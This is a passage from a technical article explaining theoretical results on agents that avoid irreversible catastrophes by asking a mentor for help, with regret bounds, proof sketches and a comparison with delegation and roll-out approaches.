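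Local generalization alone is not enough. Their Theorem 4.1 shows that if the number of queries grows more slowly than $T$, worst-case regret tends to 1, meaning that the mentor is certain to survive and the agent almost certainly does not. This holds even when the situations are random numbers between 0 and 1, and even if the agent knows $L$ and all the situations in advance.

The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into $f$ equal sections. In each section, one action has no risk and the other has a small risk that rises from 0 at the edges to $L/(2f)$ in the middle. Both actions are safe at the edges, so the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. The agent learns nothing about one section from a query in another, so it can only guess in sections where it hasn't asked.

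Suppose that $L = 1$ and the agent asks 1,000 times in a million steps. With about 31,600 sections, it has asked in at most 3% of them, so it chooses wrongly almost half a million times. Each wrong choice has an average risk of about one in 126,000, so the agent survives with a probability of about 2%. With a hundred million steps, 10,000 queries and a million sections, that probability is below one in 100,000. The number of sections has to lie between the number of queries and the number of steps. If there were as many sections as steps, each wrong choice would carry so little risk that the agent would survive with a probability of at least 61%.

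This construction lets the mentor's policy be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues therefore add the assumption that the agent knows a class of policies containing the mentor's, and that this class would be learnable if no mistake could be catastrophic. For two actions, either of two conditions is enough:

- The class has finite *Littlestone dimension* $d$. This is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner, even though some policy in the class is always right.
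- The class has finite *VC dimension* $d$, the largest number of situations for which it contains every combination of the two actions. The situations must also be *$\sigma$-smooth*, meaning that no set of them is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under a fixed reference distribution.

A finite class of $N$ policies has Littlestone dimension at most $\log_2 N$. The rules "brake if the car ahead is closer than $c$ metres", one for each number $c$, have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can keep choosing distances in the middle of the range where $c$ could still lie.

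Under these assumptions, their algorithm's regret is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T$. For $n = 1$ and a million steps, $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ is 0.01, and the agent asks the mentor on the order of 100,000 times, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both the regret and the share of steps with a query go to zero as $T$ grows.

Local generalization is also still necessary. Without it, every departure from the mentor's policy might be fatal, and no agent that asks the mentor at a vanishing rate can avoid all mistakes, even if the policy class has finite VC dimension and the situations are smooth.

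### From survival to reward

An agent can survive by doing nothing useful, so Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in MDPs with irreversible actions. They solved this problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026).

The MDP may now have infinitely many states, which are points in $n$-dimensional space. Local generalization applies to transitions, so in state $s$, replacing the mentor's action with the one the mentor would take in $s'$ changes the probability of any set of next states by at most $L\,\|s-s'\|$. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and act independently. In the Heaven-or-Hell problem, an agent that enters hell while the mentor enters heaven has a regret of $T-1$ if rewards begin on the second step.

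The proof uses three reductions, each turning a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem. In the case described here, there are two actions and the policy class has Littlestone dimension $d$. A *mistake* is an action that differs from the mentor's.

A learner that sees the mentor's choice after every step makes at most $d$ mistakes. Suppose the agent instead asks to see it at random, with probability $k/T$ at each step, and learns only from the steps where it asks. It makes at most $d$ mistakes on those steps. Those steps are a random share $k/T$ of all steps, so the expected total number of mistakes is at most $dT/k$.

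*Asking in unfamiliar states.* Before taking an action, the agent checks whether the mentor chose that action when asked in an earlier state within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one. If not, the agent asks. In the Heaven-or-Hell problem, it therefore asks on the first step. Any mistake it still makes changes the next-state probabilities by at most $L\varepsilon$. In a bounded region, the agent needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-n}$ queries before every state is close enough to an earlier one.

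*Adding up the consequences.* A mistake loses at most one unit of reward immediately. With probability at most $L\varepsilon$, it also sends the agent somewhere the mentor would not have gone, which can lose at most $T$ units. Regret is therefore at most

$$\frac{dT}{k} \;+\; T\cdot L\varepsilon\cdot\frac{dT}{k}.$$

For the third reduction, Plaut and colleagues split regret into a part due to taking worse actions in the same states and a part due to reaching worse states. The reduction works for any algorithm that avoids catastrophe under every payoff function satisfying local generalization. Because the agent never observes payoffs, we can choose them after the fact to represent the probability of reaching any set of states. Avoiding catastrophe under all such payoffs then means the agent reaches good states almost as often as the mentor.

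Their Theorem 10 uses $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$. Up to logarithms and constants, regret and the number of queries are then both of order

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

The exponent is $3/4$ for $n = 1$ and $21/22$ for $n = 10$. The table shows $T$ raised to this exponent, then divided by $T$, which gives the order of both the average regret and the share of steps with a query.

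| Horizon | $n = 1$ | $n = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 0.1 | 0.66 |
| $10^8$ | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.001 | 0.28 |

To reduce these rates to 0.1 in ten dimensions, the agent would need $10^{22}$ steps, because its queries have to cover a high-dimensional space. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" for large $n$, and suggest giving the agent recorded examples at the start so that it needs fewer queries. Other choices of $k$ and $\varepsilon$ would lower the exponent only slightly, to $2n/(2n+1)$, which is $20/21$ in ten dimensions.

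Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite MDPs in which every mistake is recoverable, so the irreversible actions are not the reason it is so high.

The agent must also know $T$ to choose $k$ and $\varepsilon$. Plaut and colleagues suggest removing this requirement with standard doubling tricks, but those don't work when an early run can end in a trap.

### What each kind of help requires

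The three approaches exchange different things for their guarantees.

| | Delegation | Roll-outs | Asking in unfamiliar states |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | finitely many | finitely many | infinitely many, in $n$ dimensions |
| What the helper provides | an action, which takes effect | samples of a policy's results | an action, which takes effect |
| What the helper must know | how to avoid every trap, and sometimes the best action | nothing about good policies | a policy worth imitating |
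| Total regret | $T^{3/4}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |
| Requests | $T^{1/4}$ | $\log T$ | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |

The last column gives regret relative to the mentor, which makes it hard to compare with the first. A mentor who jams the machine every time it comes free earns one unit every eleven steps. An agent that learns to do the same has no regret relative to this mentor but earns 91% less than an informed agent would. Kosoy's agent can overtake its mentor, but only if the mentor sometimes takes the best action.

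Kosoy's theorem does not apply if the mentor fails to avoid even one trap. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee still holds, and the agent ends up in the trap about as often as the mentor would. They measure regret against the mentor, which is the same as regret against a fully informed agent if the mentor is optimal.

Neither algorithm for learning from a mentor's actions is practical yet. Kosoy's agent has to update a probability for every pair of environment and mentor policy, which is feasible only for a short list of pairs. Plaut and colleagues' agent keeps a weight for each policy in a finite set that approximates the policy class, though it doesn't need to model the environment. For a policy class with VC dimension 10 and a run of a million steps, the known upper bound on the size of this set is about $10^{76}$.

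Both also assume that the agent observes its state completely, and that a mentor is available at every step and answers before anything irreversible happens. Plaut and colleagues' agent must also measure exactly how far its current state is from earlier ones. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

How the agent represents its states also matters. Plaut and colleagues give the example of X-rays showing spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm, which usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a representation based only on size would put two very different cases close together.

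The agent doesn't have to know $L$, but without knowing it, the agent can't tell whether its horizon is long enough for the guarantee to be informative. In one dimension, ignoring other factors, the bound $LT^{3/4}$ is smaller than $T$ only if $T$ is greater than $L^4$, so $L = 1{,}000$ requires more than a trillion steps.

Plaut and colleagues want to know what an agent can learn without a mentor. They suggest it could learn from bad experiences that aren't catastrophic, as people become more careful about what they eat after food poisoning. Their current model can't represent this because the agent learns only from the mentor's answers.
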